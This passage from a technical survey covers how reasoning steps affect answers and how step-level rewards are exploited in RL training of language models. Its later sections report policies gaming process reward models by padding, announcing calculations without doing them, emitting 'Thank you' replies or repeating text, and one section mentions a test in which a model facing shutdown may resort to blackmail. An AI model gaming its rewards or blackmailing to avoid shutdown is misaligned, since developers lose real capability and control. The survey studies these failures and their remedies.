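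### Regenerating the reasoning from a chosen sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured how much each sentence of a reasoning trace affects the final answer. They used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason, and ten competition problems that it solves between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one trace that ended in the right answer and one that did not. The twenty traces averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, the procedure was as follows:

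1. Keep everything before the sentence and have the model write the rest 100 times, so that each run starts with a fresh sentence in place of the original.
2. Do the same with the original sentence left in.
3. From the first group, drop the runs whose fresh sentence means much the same as the original.
4. Compare the final answers in the two groups.

The comparison uses KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If there are only two possible answers, a plan that raises the chance of the right one from 40% to 80% scores 0.38. A plan that lowers the chance from 60% to 20% also scores 0.38, because the score depends on how far the probabilities moved, not on the direction. A high score therefore means that a sentence affected the answer, but not necessarily that it helped.

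Plans and expressions of uncertainty (including backtracking) scored higher on average than calculations and recalled facts. Bogdan and colleagues show the averages only in charts, so the exact gap is hard to state. The most common sentences were calculations (32.7%), recalled facts (20.1%), plans (15.5%) and expressions of uncertainty (14.0%). Restatements of the problem had a moderate to high effect, and checks of earlier work had a lower one. A second model, built on Llama, gave a similar ranking.

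An older method gives the opposite result. It interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer at once, and by that measure calculations matter most. The results differ because a calculation often follows almost automatically from a plan. Once the model has decided to convert a number to decimal, it will nearly always do the conversion, so replacing the decision changes the later steps far more than replacing one line of arithmetic does.

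In one trace, the model is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first works toward 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. From sentence 6 to sentence 12, the share of continuations that reach 19 falls. It jumps at sentence 13, where the model sets out to convert the number to decimal. Forcing the model to answer immediately at that point doesn't reveal the jump, because it has announced the conversion but hasn't calculated anything. Later it gets 419,430, derives 19 digits, notices the conflict with 20, rechecks both conversions, and only then explains the discrepancy by the leading zero. Sentence 13 states a plan, as does the proposal to factor 20! and 200,000, which OpenAI's labeller rated 0.

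Doubts can also lead to a lot of work that fixes nothing. In another trace, the model must find how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers from 1 to 488. It counts 48 fours in the units place instead of 49, so it gets 89 instead of 90. Then it writes "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." This sentence raises the probability of each of five later lines of checking by 0.25 to 0.32. One of those lines rechecks the hundreds place, which the model had counted correctly, and the trace still ends in the wrong answer.

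Bogdan and colleagues also studied attention heads, the components of a model that draw on earlier parts of the text. Some heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks. Switching off 512 of these heads cut accuracy on 32 problems from 64.1% to 27.7%, while switching off 512 other heads in the same layers cut it to 37.3%. The heads that concentrate on a few sentences therefore matter somewhat more than the others, but removing over a quarter of a model's heads lowers accuracy a lot whichever ones are removed.

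These findings come from ten problems, chosen because the model's success on them was uncertain. The analysis also leaves out every sentence written after the model had settled on an answer, which was defined as giving the same answer in over 98% of continuations. It therefore provides little evidence about extra checks at the end of a solution.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found a further problem with the method. When they removed an idea, the model often wrote it again a few sentences later, so a single replacement could make an important sentence look unimportant. They therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the whole trace. They tested this on a decision rather than a mathematics problem. In the test, a model acting as a company's assistant learns that it will be shut down and may resort to blackmail. With single replacements, all kinds of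 sentence looked about equally important, but when the ideas were kept out of the whole trace, plans looked more important than other sentences.

They also found that inserting sentences written by people into the reasoning barely changed the decision, while inserting similar sentences the model might have written there changed it much more. Both findings suggest that tests which delete or edit one line at a time tend to underestimate the line's effect.

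### Showing a model failed attempts before training

If wrong turns help a model search, training on them should make it search better. Early evidence comes from Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 in which the target can be any number. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained two copies of a small language model from scratch on 500,000 Countdown problems. They trained one copy only on correct solutions with no wrong turns, and the other on the full records of simple search programs, including dead ends and returns to earlier positions. Only about 57% of those records reached the target. On new problems, the copy trained on searches solved 51.27%, compared with 25.73% for the copy trained on correct solutions.

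Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which counted a problem as solved if a correct path appeared anywhere in the output. The first model could try many combinations in one answer, while the second gave only one path. A fairer test would have given the second model several tries. Still, the first model had learned to produce those extra attempts itself, from data in which more than two-fifths of the examples failed.

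*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) used Countdown again to compare two pretrained models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Both started with low scores and received the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning on outcomes. Qwen ended at about 60% and Llama at about 30%. Before this training, Qwen was already much more likely to check its results and abandon failing approaches.

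To test whether those habits caused the difference, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on example solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then repeated the reinforcement learning.

| Examples shown to Llama first | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Empty reasoning, or placeholder text as long as the real examples | About 30–35% |
| Backtracking, checking, subgoals and working backwards from the target | Level with Qwen or better |
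| The same habits, but only in solutions with wrong answers | Same as with right answers |

The placeholder text rules out length alone as the explanation. The last row matters more for labelling, because its examples worked just as well even though none of them reached the target. Any scheme that judged steps by whether they led to a right answer would have rejected all of these examples.

After Llama was trained on examples of all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and checking but weakened the two forms of planning, setting subgoals and working backwards. This is in some tension with the importance of plans in *Thought Anchors*, though the tasks differ. In Countdown, trying another combination takes little effort and the result is immediately clear, so planning helps less than it does in a long competition problem.

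Early in training, Qwen wrote out its checks, with remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it went through one combination after another without comment. It was still testing candidates, but a grader who counted written checks would have recorded a decline.

Because Claude's examples were all about Countdown and Claude is a stronger model than Llama, Gandhi and colleagues ran another test using ordinary mathematical web pages. They sorted the pages by whether the text contained the four habits, had a Qwen model rewrite both groups in the same format, and trained a separate copy of Llama further on each group. After reinforcement learning, the copy trained on pages with the habits matched Qwen, while the other improved little. Since the same model rewrote both groups, its style cannot explain the difference. The final test was still Countdown, and both models had only three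 billion parameters.

### How often a second look changes the answer

The case for reflection looks weaker in a study of finished solutions, where it rarely changed the answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used a language model to mark every line that stated an answer, and treated everything after the first such line as reflection. In over 90% of cases, a stated answer matched the one before it. Changes from wrong to right mostly made up less than 2% of cases. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

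The 2% figure understates how much reflection helps, because reflection cannot correct a first answer that is already right. A fairer measure is the share of wrong first answers that reflection corrected. The table averages Kang and colleagues' results over the eight models. The fourth column gives the net gain (wrong answers corrected minus right answers that became wrong) as a share of the wrong first answers.

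| Problem set | First answer right | Final answer right | Wrong first answers repaired, net | Answers stated per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (easiest) | 90.9% | 94.7% | 42% | 5.6 |
| AMC | 88.5% | 89.0% | 5% | 4.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 69.2% | 75.1% | 19% | 4.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 73.8% | 2% | 3.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.1% | 64.2% | 5% | 3.4 |

On MATH-500, reflection corrected about two in five wrong first answers. Some of these corrections may not be real, because a language model marked which lines were answers, and human checkers rejected about 6% of the lines it marked. If it marks an intermediate result as an answer, the solution looks as if it began with an error and then fixed it. On the two AIME sets, which are hard competition papers, reflection corrected almost no wrong first answers. The models also restated their answers most often on the easiest problems, where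 they made the fewest mistakes.

Kang and colleagues then stopped one model, Qwen3-8B, at its first answer. This reduced token use by 29.9% and accuracy by an average of 3.8 points, with drops of 3.0 points on MATH-500 and 5.8 on AIME 2025. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by 4.2 points, although the accuracy of the first and final answers in the full solutions had differed by only 0.4 points. Perhaps the program that detected answers sometimes stopped the model before it had reached one.

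Changing approach in the middle of a solution differs from checking at the end, and is rarer. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) used GPT-4o to look for such changes in over a million traces, mostly from small models, and found them in 6.31%. In mathematics, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters was right 14.4% of the time when it changed approach and 32.7% of the time when it did not. On cryptic crosswords, accuracy was higher with a change of approach (20.1%) than without one (9.6%), but after adjusting for which clues were involved, the difference was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

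The mathematics result does not show that changing approach does harm, because models presumably change approach when an attempt is already going badly. Comparing traces for the same problem shrinks the gap to about eight points, but even that comparison cannot distinguish a change that ruined a solution from one that came too late to save it.

An intervention gives better evidence. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro ran the same model a second time with an added line telling it to reconsider, and its accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Over 320,000 pairs of runs, 50,574 answers went from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. Many of those changes are probably chance, since two runs of one model often disagree, but chance alone would produce about as many changes in each direction. On crosswords the counts were nearly equal, with 5,380 answers going from wrong to right and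 5,004 from right to wrong.

Reflection seems to help when there is something to fix. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) sorts questions by human-rated difficulty and by how many of the model's sampled answers were right. On easy questions, reflection helped only when most, but not all, of the answers were wrong. On medium questions, it helped when most or all were wrong and often did harm when half or more were right, except when 75% were right.

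Checks also fail because the model does not look for the cause of an error. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) examines what two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, do after giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five failed answers, all by fixing the formatting. QwQ corrected none and turned three right answers into wrong ones. In many of the traces, the model starts again without working out why its previous attempt went wrong. *FoE* (2026) reports that when a model produces several solutions in one trace, its reflection becomes rarer, less complete and shallower in the later ones. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026), based on 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B, associates early, isolated reversals with success and late clusters of reversals with diminishing returns.

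Models can also change their answers without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) concerns models that reason in internal vectors instead of text, so there are no written steps to label. In 32% of cases, the model settled on one answer for several steps and then moved to another, and 52% of those reversals ended at the correct answer. The abandoned answer was usually the wrong option that most resembled the question.

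### Labelling a step after the outcome is known

Sentence 13 in the base-16 trace, the decision to convert to decimal, and the "Wait" in the page-number trace are both sensible steps. The conversion rescued its solution, while the "Wait" led to several checks that missed the error. A labeller who saw only the text up to each step would have had little reason to rate them differently. At that point, the conversion even looked like a slow route to an answer the model already had.

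One remedy is to label each step after the solution is over, according to what it led to. For a failed attempt, these hindsight labels work well only if they also account for what the model learned from it. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) explains why with a mathematical model of search. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps with two choices at each, and only one of the roughly million paths is right. Recognising that the first step of a finished wrong solution was wrong removes half of the paths, whereas ruling out only that solution removes one.

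Wolf and colleagues prove that if a model can usually find its earliest mistake, at least after meeting the same failure several times, the number of attempts it needs grows only polynomially with the length of the solution. With independent attempts, the number can grow exponentially. But if the model keeps locating its errors in the second half of the solution, it learns almost nothing about the start from its failures. In the 20-step example, a thousand failed attempts would leave its chance of choosing the right first step unchanged. The same failed attempt can therefore be very useful or useless depending on the diagnosis that follows, so a label on the attempt alone cannot show how useful it is.

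They also tracked real models on AIME 2025, estimating the chance of reaching the correct answer from successive points in each trace. This chance generally rose in traces that ended correctly. Self-correction sometimes raised it, in some cases sharply, and sometimes lowered it. A scheme that labels each step by this change would reward some corrections and penalise others that read much the same.

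Labelling steps in hindsight also confuses good decisions with lucky ones. If a model rechecks 100 answers, ten of which are wrong, and the checks repair four and spoil one, accuracy rises from 90% to 93%. A labeller looking back would call four checks useful, one harmful and 95 redundant. A policy trained on those labels would mostly learn to stop checking, and it would lose the four repairs too, because it cannot predict which checks will help.

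A better label would credit the decision to check with its average effect, which here is 0.03. Resampling from the sentence that announces the check can estimate this in principle, but the sampling noise is again too large. Even with the 100 continuations on each side that Bogdan and colleagues used, the typical error would be about 0.04, which is larger than the effect.

Hindsight labels also don't measure how useful a step is as training material. Kang and colleagues took correct solutions that stated the answer more than six times and made six versions of each, cut off after the first through the sixth statement. They then fine-tuned two models on each version, keeping the total amount of text equal. By any measure of contribution to the answer, everything between the first statement and the sixth was redundant. Yet the models trained on the longest version scored 4.05 points higher than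 those trained on the shortest, even though they saw only about half as many problems.

Almost all of the gain came from better first answers (3.75 points), and only 0.3 points came from reflection. Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra text exposes a model to other ways of solving the same problem. Adding more examples in which reflection corrects mistakes had no clear effect, and did not make the models better at correcting themselves.

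Labels assigned in advance can still be useful. The judge that Zhang and colleagues used assessed steps without seeing how the solution ended, yet steering Qwen3-4B towards the steps it favoured raised the number of AIME 2025 problems solved within four tries from 21 to 25 out of 30. The best method that only made the attempts more varied solved 23. The judge had an easier task than most labellers, because the researchers took up to 32 alternatives from the same point in a solution and used only the points where it approved some and rejected others. The steering also averages over many judgements, so it can work even if a fair number of them are wrong.

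## Training experiments in which such steps are rewarded

A process reward model (PRM) that is often wrong can still be useful for steering a model's generation, but reinforcement learning trains the policy to write whatever steps the PRM overrates. When researchers rewarded every step that a PRM accepted, their policies soon produced steps that the PRM accepted but that did not help reach the answer.

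### A reward for every acceptable step

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small open model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Some runs rewarded only right answers, and others added a PRM's score for every step. The PRM was trained on hard labels like those in *Math-Shepherd*, based on eight rollouts per step from a 7-billion-parameter model.

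For a solution with K steps, the reward was

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K + 5 × C,

where each r is a PRM score between 0 and 1, and C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A further term penalised drift from the original model. Six steps at 0.97 each therefore earned more than a right answer did.

The table shows accuracy on MATH in percent. In greedy decoding the model always picks the most likely next token, and in sampling it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. An epoch is one pass through the training problems, and the full runs lasted five epochs.

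| Reward | Greedy | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Right answers only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Plus raw step scores, after one epoch | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Plus normalised step scores, after two epochs | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Plus normalised step scores, after five epochs | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| Plus step scores with Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Plus step scores with Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
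| Plus step scores with Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

After one epoch of training on raw step scores, the model was less than half as accurate as before. Normalising the scores, a common practice, only delayed the collapse. Adding a learned reward for whole solutions gave 30.57% accuracy, almost the same as rewarding correct answers alone, so learned rewards are not harmful in themselves.

In one example of this failure, the policy was asked for the tenth term of a sequence, and its solution began with "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula", "Plug numbers into formula" and "Solve". The PRM scored these steps between 0.93 and 0.98, although none of them contains a number. Later steps were single words such as "ready" and "nothing", and one was an emoji. The solution received a total reward of 146.42, as much as 29 correct answers would receive.

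The PRM scored the nonsense steps low, at 0.12 to 0.20. But the scores are summed, so any score above zero adds to the total, and 42 steps at 0.12 earn as much reward as a right answer. The five announcements are a harder case because they contain no error, so a high score for correctness is defensible. A better error detector would have lowered the scores for the nonsense steps but not for the announcements.

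### Limiting what a solution can collect

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

reward for step k = min(r_k − η, 0).

A step that reaches the threshold earns nothing, and a step below it incurs a penalty. Delta subtracts the next step's score from each step's own:

- reward for step k = r_k − r_{k+1}, up to the third-last step
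- reward for the second-last step = r_{K−1}
- reward for the last step = 0, because the check on the answer already covers it.

When Delta is summed from step k onwards, the later scores cancel, as they do with progress rewards. But Delta is the old value minus the new one, the reverse of a progress reward, so the sum is r_k, the score of step k itself, rather than any improvement that step made.

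The next table applies the rules to the scores from the sequence problem, as if the solution contained only the five announcements or those five followed by the three nonsense steps. The 0.9 threshold is only an illustration.

| Rule | Five announcements | With three nonsense steps |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | 4.78 | 5.23 |
| Clip | 0 | −2.25 |
| Delta | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Clip, then Delta | 0 | 0 |

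Both remedies stop padding from raising the reward, but neither measures whether a step is useful. Under Delta, an announcement scored at 0.98 still gets slightly more credit than a difficult calculation scored at 0.90, although the reward for a right answer is far larger than that difference. With both remedies together, each step before the last is credited with its own clipped score, which is zero if the PRM's score meets the threshold. A restatement and a breakthrough that both meet it therefore get the same step reward, and only the final answer can distinguish them. Clip also depends heavily on the PRM, because it penalizes a sound but unusual step that scores below the threshold.

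Rewarding both steps and right answers beat rewarding right answers alone by 0.86 points, or 43 of MATH's 5,000 test problems. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on five other Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Across all six, the step rewards raised sampling accuracy by 0.41 to 1.84 points, while greedy accuracy changed by −0.42 to +0.86 points and pass@16 by −0.18 to +0.44. The policies became a little more reliable, but there is hardly any sign that they could solve problems they couldn't solve before.

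Two older remedies, a penalty for each step and a rule that divides the reward by the number of steps, did worse on solutions that the researchers had padded by hand. Under the step penalty, adding nonsense or repeating a step from the middle still increased the reward. Under both remedies, repeating "The answer is 110" enough times earned a higher reward than the original solution.

### Rewarding the share of correct steps

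Unlike a sum, the share of steps marked correct cannot grow without limit, but padding can still raise it. If a PRM marks 4 of 5 steps correct, the share is 0.80. If the policy then splits the 4 correct steps into 19, the share rises to 0.95 even though the error remains.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) observed this in training in *SPARK*. They first trained their policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, to mark where each step begins and ends. Their 14-billion-parameter PRM writes an explanation and a verdict for each step, then a yes or no for the whole solution. They trained it on another model's majority verdicts, so no stage of the training used reference answers.

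They used GRPO, which samples a group of solutions to the same problem, here 16, and credits each solution with its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. They compared four reward rules. In the table, y is 1 if the PRM's final verdict is yes and 0 if it is no, and k is the number of steps marked correct out of n.

| Rule | How it works |
|---|---|
| Process-Aware | Reward = y |
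| Step-Augmented | Reward = 0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y |
| Selective Advantage | Starts from Process-Aware credit, then removes positive credit from steps marked incorrect and negative credit from steps marked correct |
| Global Step-Reward | 0.8 × Process-Aware credit + 0.2 × step credit, where each step earns +1/n or −1/n, normalised over all steps in the group and summed from that step to the end |

The first rule is a verdict-only reward, despite its name. For the first two rules, a solution with an invalid format earns nothing.

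Under the Step-Augmented rule, both the reward and the number of steps rose throughout training, but final accuracy was the lowest of the four. Padding never raises a rejected solution's reward above an accepted one's, since rejected solutions get at most 0.4 and accepted ones at least 0.6. But GRPO's normalisation magnifies small differences in reward. Suppose all 16 solutions to a problem are accepted, half with a share of 0.80 and half with 0.95. Their rewards are 0.92 and 0.98, which normalisation turns into credits of −1 and +1. Eight wrong and eight right solutions would get the same credits under the verdict-only rule.

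Rahman and colleagues print two solutions to a problem that asks for the sum of all bases b above 9 in which 17_b divides 97_b. Both reach the right answer, 70, but the policy's solution after 80 training steps has 19 steps, and its solution after 270 has 39. Converting the two numbers to ordinary notation takes two lines in the earlier solution and nine in the later one, including "Similarly, 97_b is another number in base b."

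The longer solution also contains an error that the shorter one does not. It lists 14 among the divisors of 56 that are greater than 16, then discards it two lines later. Even if the PRM caught this, the share would be 38 of 39, or 0.974. The same error in a 19-step solution would bring the share down to 0.947. Padding therefore reduced the penalty for an error, though one pair of solutions is not enough to show that it also made errors more common.

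Selective Advantage also inflated the number of steps when it had no separate step penalty. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the PRM marking few steps wrong in long solutions, so that the rule filtered out very little. The formula suggests another cause, since a restatement marked correct gets positive credit when the solution succeeds but no negative credit when it fails. If half of a group succeeds, a restatement that appears equally often in successful and failed solutions gets an average credit of +0.5, compared with zero under the verdict-only rule.

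Selective Advantage averaged 44.0% accuracy across MATH-500 and two AIME exams, compared with 41.19% for Global Step-Reward and 41.13% for the verdict-only reward. An AIME exam has only 30 problems, so one problem moves this average by 1.1 points, and Selective Advantage's lead is equivalent to fewer than three AIME problems. In the paper's final results, the verdict-only policy scores 85.4%, 30.0% and 20.0% on the same three tests, for an average of 45.1%, which is higher than Selective Advantage's 44.0%. Choices about how and when to test a policy can therefore matter as much as the reward rule. Rahman and colleagues also do not specify their step penalty, so it is hard to tell how much it contributed.

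### Whole solutions in a single step

Global Step-Reward failed in the opposite direction, with the policy putting each whole solution inside one pair of step markers when there was no step penalty. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to dividing the reward by the number of steps, since a single correct step earns 1/1 while each correct step in a five-step solution earns 1/5.

The preference for fewer steps comes from subtracting the average step reward from each step's reward. Dividing the reward among steps does not create this preference by itself, because five steps at 1/5 also add up to 1. Suppose a group has two correct solutions with the same reasoning, one written as a single step and the other as five. The six steps then have one reward of 1 and five of 0.2, with a mean of 0.33. Before scaling, the single step gets +0.67, while each of the five gets −0.13, which adds up to −0.67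 at the start of the solution.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, saw the same collapse with a different reward. They subtracted the other solutions' average reward per step from each step's reward, which penalised solutions more heavily the more steps they had. Their PRM recognised steps by blank lines, and the policy stopped writing blank lines. Averaging over tokens instead, with a fixed maximum length, removed the bias.

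This collapse does not involve neutral steps. It also defeats the purpose of process supervision, because a PRM that treats a solution as one step can give it only one score.

### Crediting the weakest step

The main proposal of Cheng and colleagues is to replace the sum with the minimum in training, as many developers already do when ranking solutions. Let w be the step with the lowest PRM score. Then

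- credit for step t = the lowest score in the solution, if t is at or before w
- credit for step t = 0, if t comes after w.

Steps before the worst one share its score because they led up to it. In practice, the researchers multiply each score r_i by a weight,

exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T),

and then sum as usual. At a low temperature T, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score. They trained with T = 0.1.

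They illustrate the difference with a nine-step solution. They call the first three steps "thinking", and the other six are the solution proper. T is 1 in this example, which spreads the credit more widely.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM score | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.53 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
| Summed credit | 2.54 | 1.57 | 0.82 | −0.17 | −1.07 | −0.54 | −1.24 | −0.54 | −0.32 |
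| Minimum-based credit | −0.14 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.27 | −0.32 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.05 |

Summing the scores encourages the three introductory steps and discourages all six steps that carry out the calculation. Taking the minimum discourages every step, most of all the first one with a negative score. Yet the example solution is right, although Cheng and colleagues describe its low-scoring steps as incorrect. It rotates one complex number around another by 45 degrees and gets the correct answer, 6 − 5i. So taking the minimum does not protect a correct solution from a PRM's false alarms.

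Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with summed rewards collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, the model's average accuracy on five mathematics tests was about 30%, compared with 39.5% before training. In one result, which Cheng and colleagues call "only thinking, not solving", a policy was asked to compute 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, which equals 12. It wrote seven headed steps about which identities to use. The last step was to add up the results, but the policy had not calculated any. The factor-tree ratings in PRM800K suggested the same incentive to announce a calculation without doing it.

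With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The table gives the average over the five tests for each run's best checkpoint.

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 39.5% |
| Right answers only | 48.3% |
| PRM scores only, minimum-based | 49.3% |
| PRM scores, plus right answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

Most of the last row's lead comes from one test, AMC 2023, where that policy solved 33 of 40 problems and the other two solved 24 each. On the remaining four tests, the three trained policies average between 45.3% and 46.0%. The clearer benefit of PRM scores is speed, since policies trained with them needed about 30% as many training steps to match the MATH-500 accuracy of answer-only training.

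Using the minimum step score favors solutions with almost nothing in them, because each added step is another chance of a low score. In every run that used only PRM scores, the policy eventually replied with text such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or with nothing at all. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this happened at training step 270. Cheng and colleagues attribute it to the PRM scoring each step without seeing whether anything follows. Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems prevented this, but the version that summed step scores collapsed at training step 25 with or without those checks.

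Answer checks did not stop every kind of padding. When the researchers doubled the weight of the PRM scores on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, training was normal until about step 360. Then the policy began writing long, repetitive solutions that passed the answer check because they still contained the right answer. Within five updates, accuracy fell sharply. The researchers tried using a program that detects repeated strings to give repetitive solutions a reward of 0, but the policy switched to repeating itself in different words.

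### Neutral steps, arithmetic or a bad scorer

Researchers disagree about the main cause of these failures. In a survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), Liu, Xu and colleagues blame noisy step scores, which may result from a shortage of labelled steps. Cheng and colleagues blame the summing of step rewards. One way to separate the explanations is to ask whether a PRM that never missed an error would have prevented each failure. The answers in the second column are deduced, since nobody has such a PRM.

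| Failure | Prevented by perfect error detection? | What helped in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Empty announcements | No, they contain no errors | Clip and Delta |
| Plans without calculations | No | Minimum-based credit |
| One step split into many | No, an error would still be a smaller share | Verdict-only reward |
| A whole solution in one step | No | An average that ignores the number of steps |
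| A reply of "Thank you" | Only if the PRM also judged completeness | Checking some answers |
| Repetition around a right answer | No | Nothing they tried |

Summing step rewards explains why the first two failures came so quickly, which noise alone does not. But the aggregation rule determines only whether such steps increase the total reward. The failures also require steps that the PRM accepts even though they contribute nothing, and neutral steps are the easiest to produce. The "Thank you" reply is different because it exploits the PRM's inability to distinguish an opening remark from a finished answer.

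Rahman and colleagues found that the PRM could fail as a scorer even when they didn't reward individual steps. Before they required a single final answer with nothing after it, the policy got a problem about walking speeds wrong and then added a valid but irrelevant solution that multiplied a small matrix by −½. The PRM gave the whole text a reward of 1. Under this kind of training, the policy's reward reached the maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while its test accuracy fell almost to zero.

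*VeriGate* (2026) also describes a policy, trained on a PRM's scores for whole solutions, that wrote a well-organised solution containing a basic error and received a high score. The score was a product of step scores, which extra steps cannot raise, so padding does not explain this failure and treating neutral steps differently would not fix it.

### Later experiments and larger models

*Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) describes similar behaviour outside ordinary mathematics, in policies rewarded for longer reasoning about charts. The policies padded their reasoning with blank lines or identical steps, and some runs never recovered. Because the reward depended on length, this could happen without any scoring error by a PRM. To address it, the researchers introduced the length reward gradually.

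In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), researchers trained a scoring model with a process reward that measured how closely its critiques matched human ones. Late in training, the model repeated the same critique many times, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. The researchers then instructed the judge comparing the critiques to check for repeated arguments first.

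The most informative experiment on neutral steps rewards behaviour that is useful in moderation. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trains a model to edit videos in a series of actions, with step rewards for looking at the footage, reasoning and reflecting. After update 30, the step reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The researchers suggest that the model may have used its limited turns on inspection and reflection. They then reduced the weight of the step reward to zero between updates 20 and 30. The average score on three types of task was 0.568, compared with 0.559 when training on outcomes alone, and the model still reflected more often than under a fixed weight.

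It is uncertain whether larger models are less prone to step inflation. Gao, Rahman, Cheng and their colleagues all trained policies of 7 billion parameters or fewer. The nearest evidence on scale comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which a weak scorer, GPT-4o-mini, checked answers to medical prompts against lists of criteria. Policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all learned to get credit from the scorer for criteria that a panel of stronger models marked as unmet. Among newly credited criteria, the share credited falsely grew at a comparable rate at each size, although the panel rated the larger policies' answers as better. The rewards applied to whole answers, so the result is only weak evidence about step inflation, but it gives no reason to expect size alone to prevent it.

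### Choosing among the remedies

The remedies address different parts of the problem, and a developer may need several. Clip, Delta and the minimum all limit the total reward for a solution. Of the three, only Delta does not inherently favour shorter solutions, because its total depends only on the first step's score and the final result. Using the minimum instead of a sum had the most dramatic effect, but the effect lasted only when training included some checked answers. None of these studies compared the three under the same conditions.

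If a program can check the answer, a developer can also restrict when step scores count. *VeriGate* uses them only when the checker gives GRPO no learning signal, for example because every solution in a group is wrong. This produced far fewer wrong solutions with high PRM scores than training on the PRM alone. It also gives a policy less opportunity to gain reward from padding on problems where the checker does provide a signal.

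*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) uses no positive rewards in one part of its feedback, so that this part gives the agent no reason to add steps. Its rules penalise the agent for running the same command three times in a row, for commands that do nothing, and for any turn before the last that contains no action. The researchers report that these rules largely prevent step inflation. But a turn in which the agent only thinks through its next move also contains no action, so it gets the same penalty as an idle turn.

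## Training experiments in which such steps are penalised

A penalty removes the incentive to pad a solution, but can also remove text the policy needs. *SCOPE-RL* tries to avoid this by labelling each step before penalising it and by penalising only solutions with a correct answer.

### Penalties inside a correctness gate

*SCOPE-RL* trains in two stages, and only the second penalises steps. In the first stage, whenever fewer than half of eight attempts at a problem succeed, the policy gets a chain of sub-questions leading up to that problem and earns credit for those it answers correctly before its first mistake. In the second stage, the policy works on the original problems, and a program checks each final answer. A wrong answer earns 0 (the correctness gate). If the answer is right, GPT-4.1-mini splits the reasoning into steps and labels each one.

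| Label | What the step does | Penalty weight |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | Advances the solution, for example by choosing a strategy or splitting it into cases | none |
| Mechanical | Carries out routine work correctly, such as arithmetic | 0.05 |
| Redundant | Repeats or re-derives something already established | 0.20 |
| Reversion | Needlessly doubts or undoes correct work | 0.25 |
| Error | Contains a mistake | 0.40 |

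The reward for a correct solution with N steps is S × Φ × κ, where

- S is the share of steps labelled useful
- Φ is the product, over the other four labels, of 1 − (penalty weight × share of steps with that label)
- κ = 1 / (1 + 0.5 ln(N + 1)), which falls slowly as the number of steps grows.

The earlier six-line search for two numbers that add up to 20 and multiply to 91 has a restatement, a plan, the guess "perhaps one of the numbers is 9", a line that rules out 9, the derivation of 7 and 13, and an extra check. Suppose the judge labels the restatement and the check redundant, and the plan and the derivation useful. The two lines about 9 are harder to label. The table gives the reward under two possible labellings of those lines, then for shorter versions of the solution.

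| Version | Useful steps | Φ | κ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six lines, both lines about 9 useful | 4 of 6 | 0.933 | 0.507 | 0.315 |
| All six lines, the guess an error and its rejection mechanical | 2 of 6 | 0.864 | 0.507 | 0.146 |
| Without the lines about 9 | 2 of 4 | 0.900 | 0.554 | 0.249 |
| Plan and derivation only | 2 of 2 | 1 | 0.645 | 0.645 |
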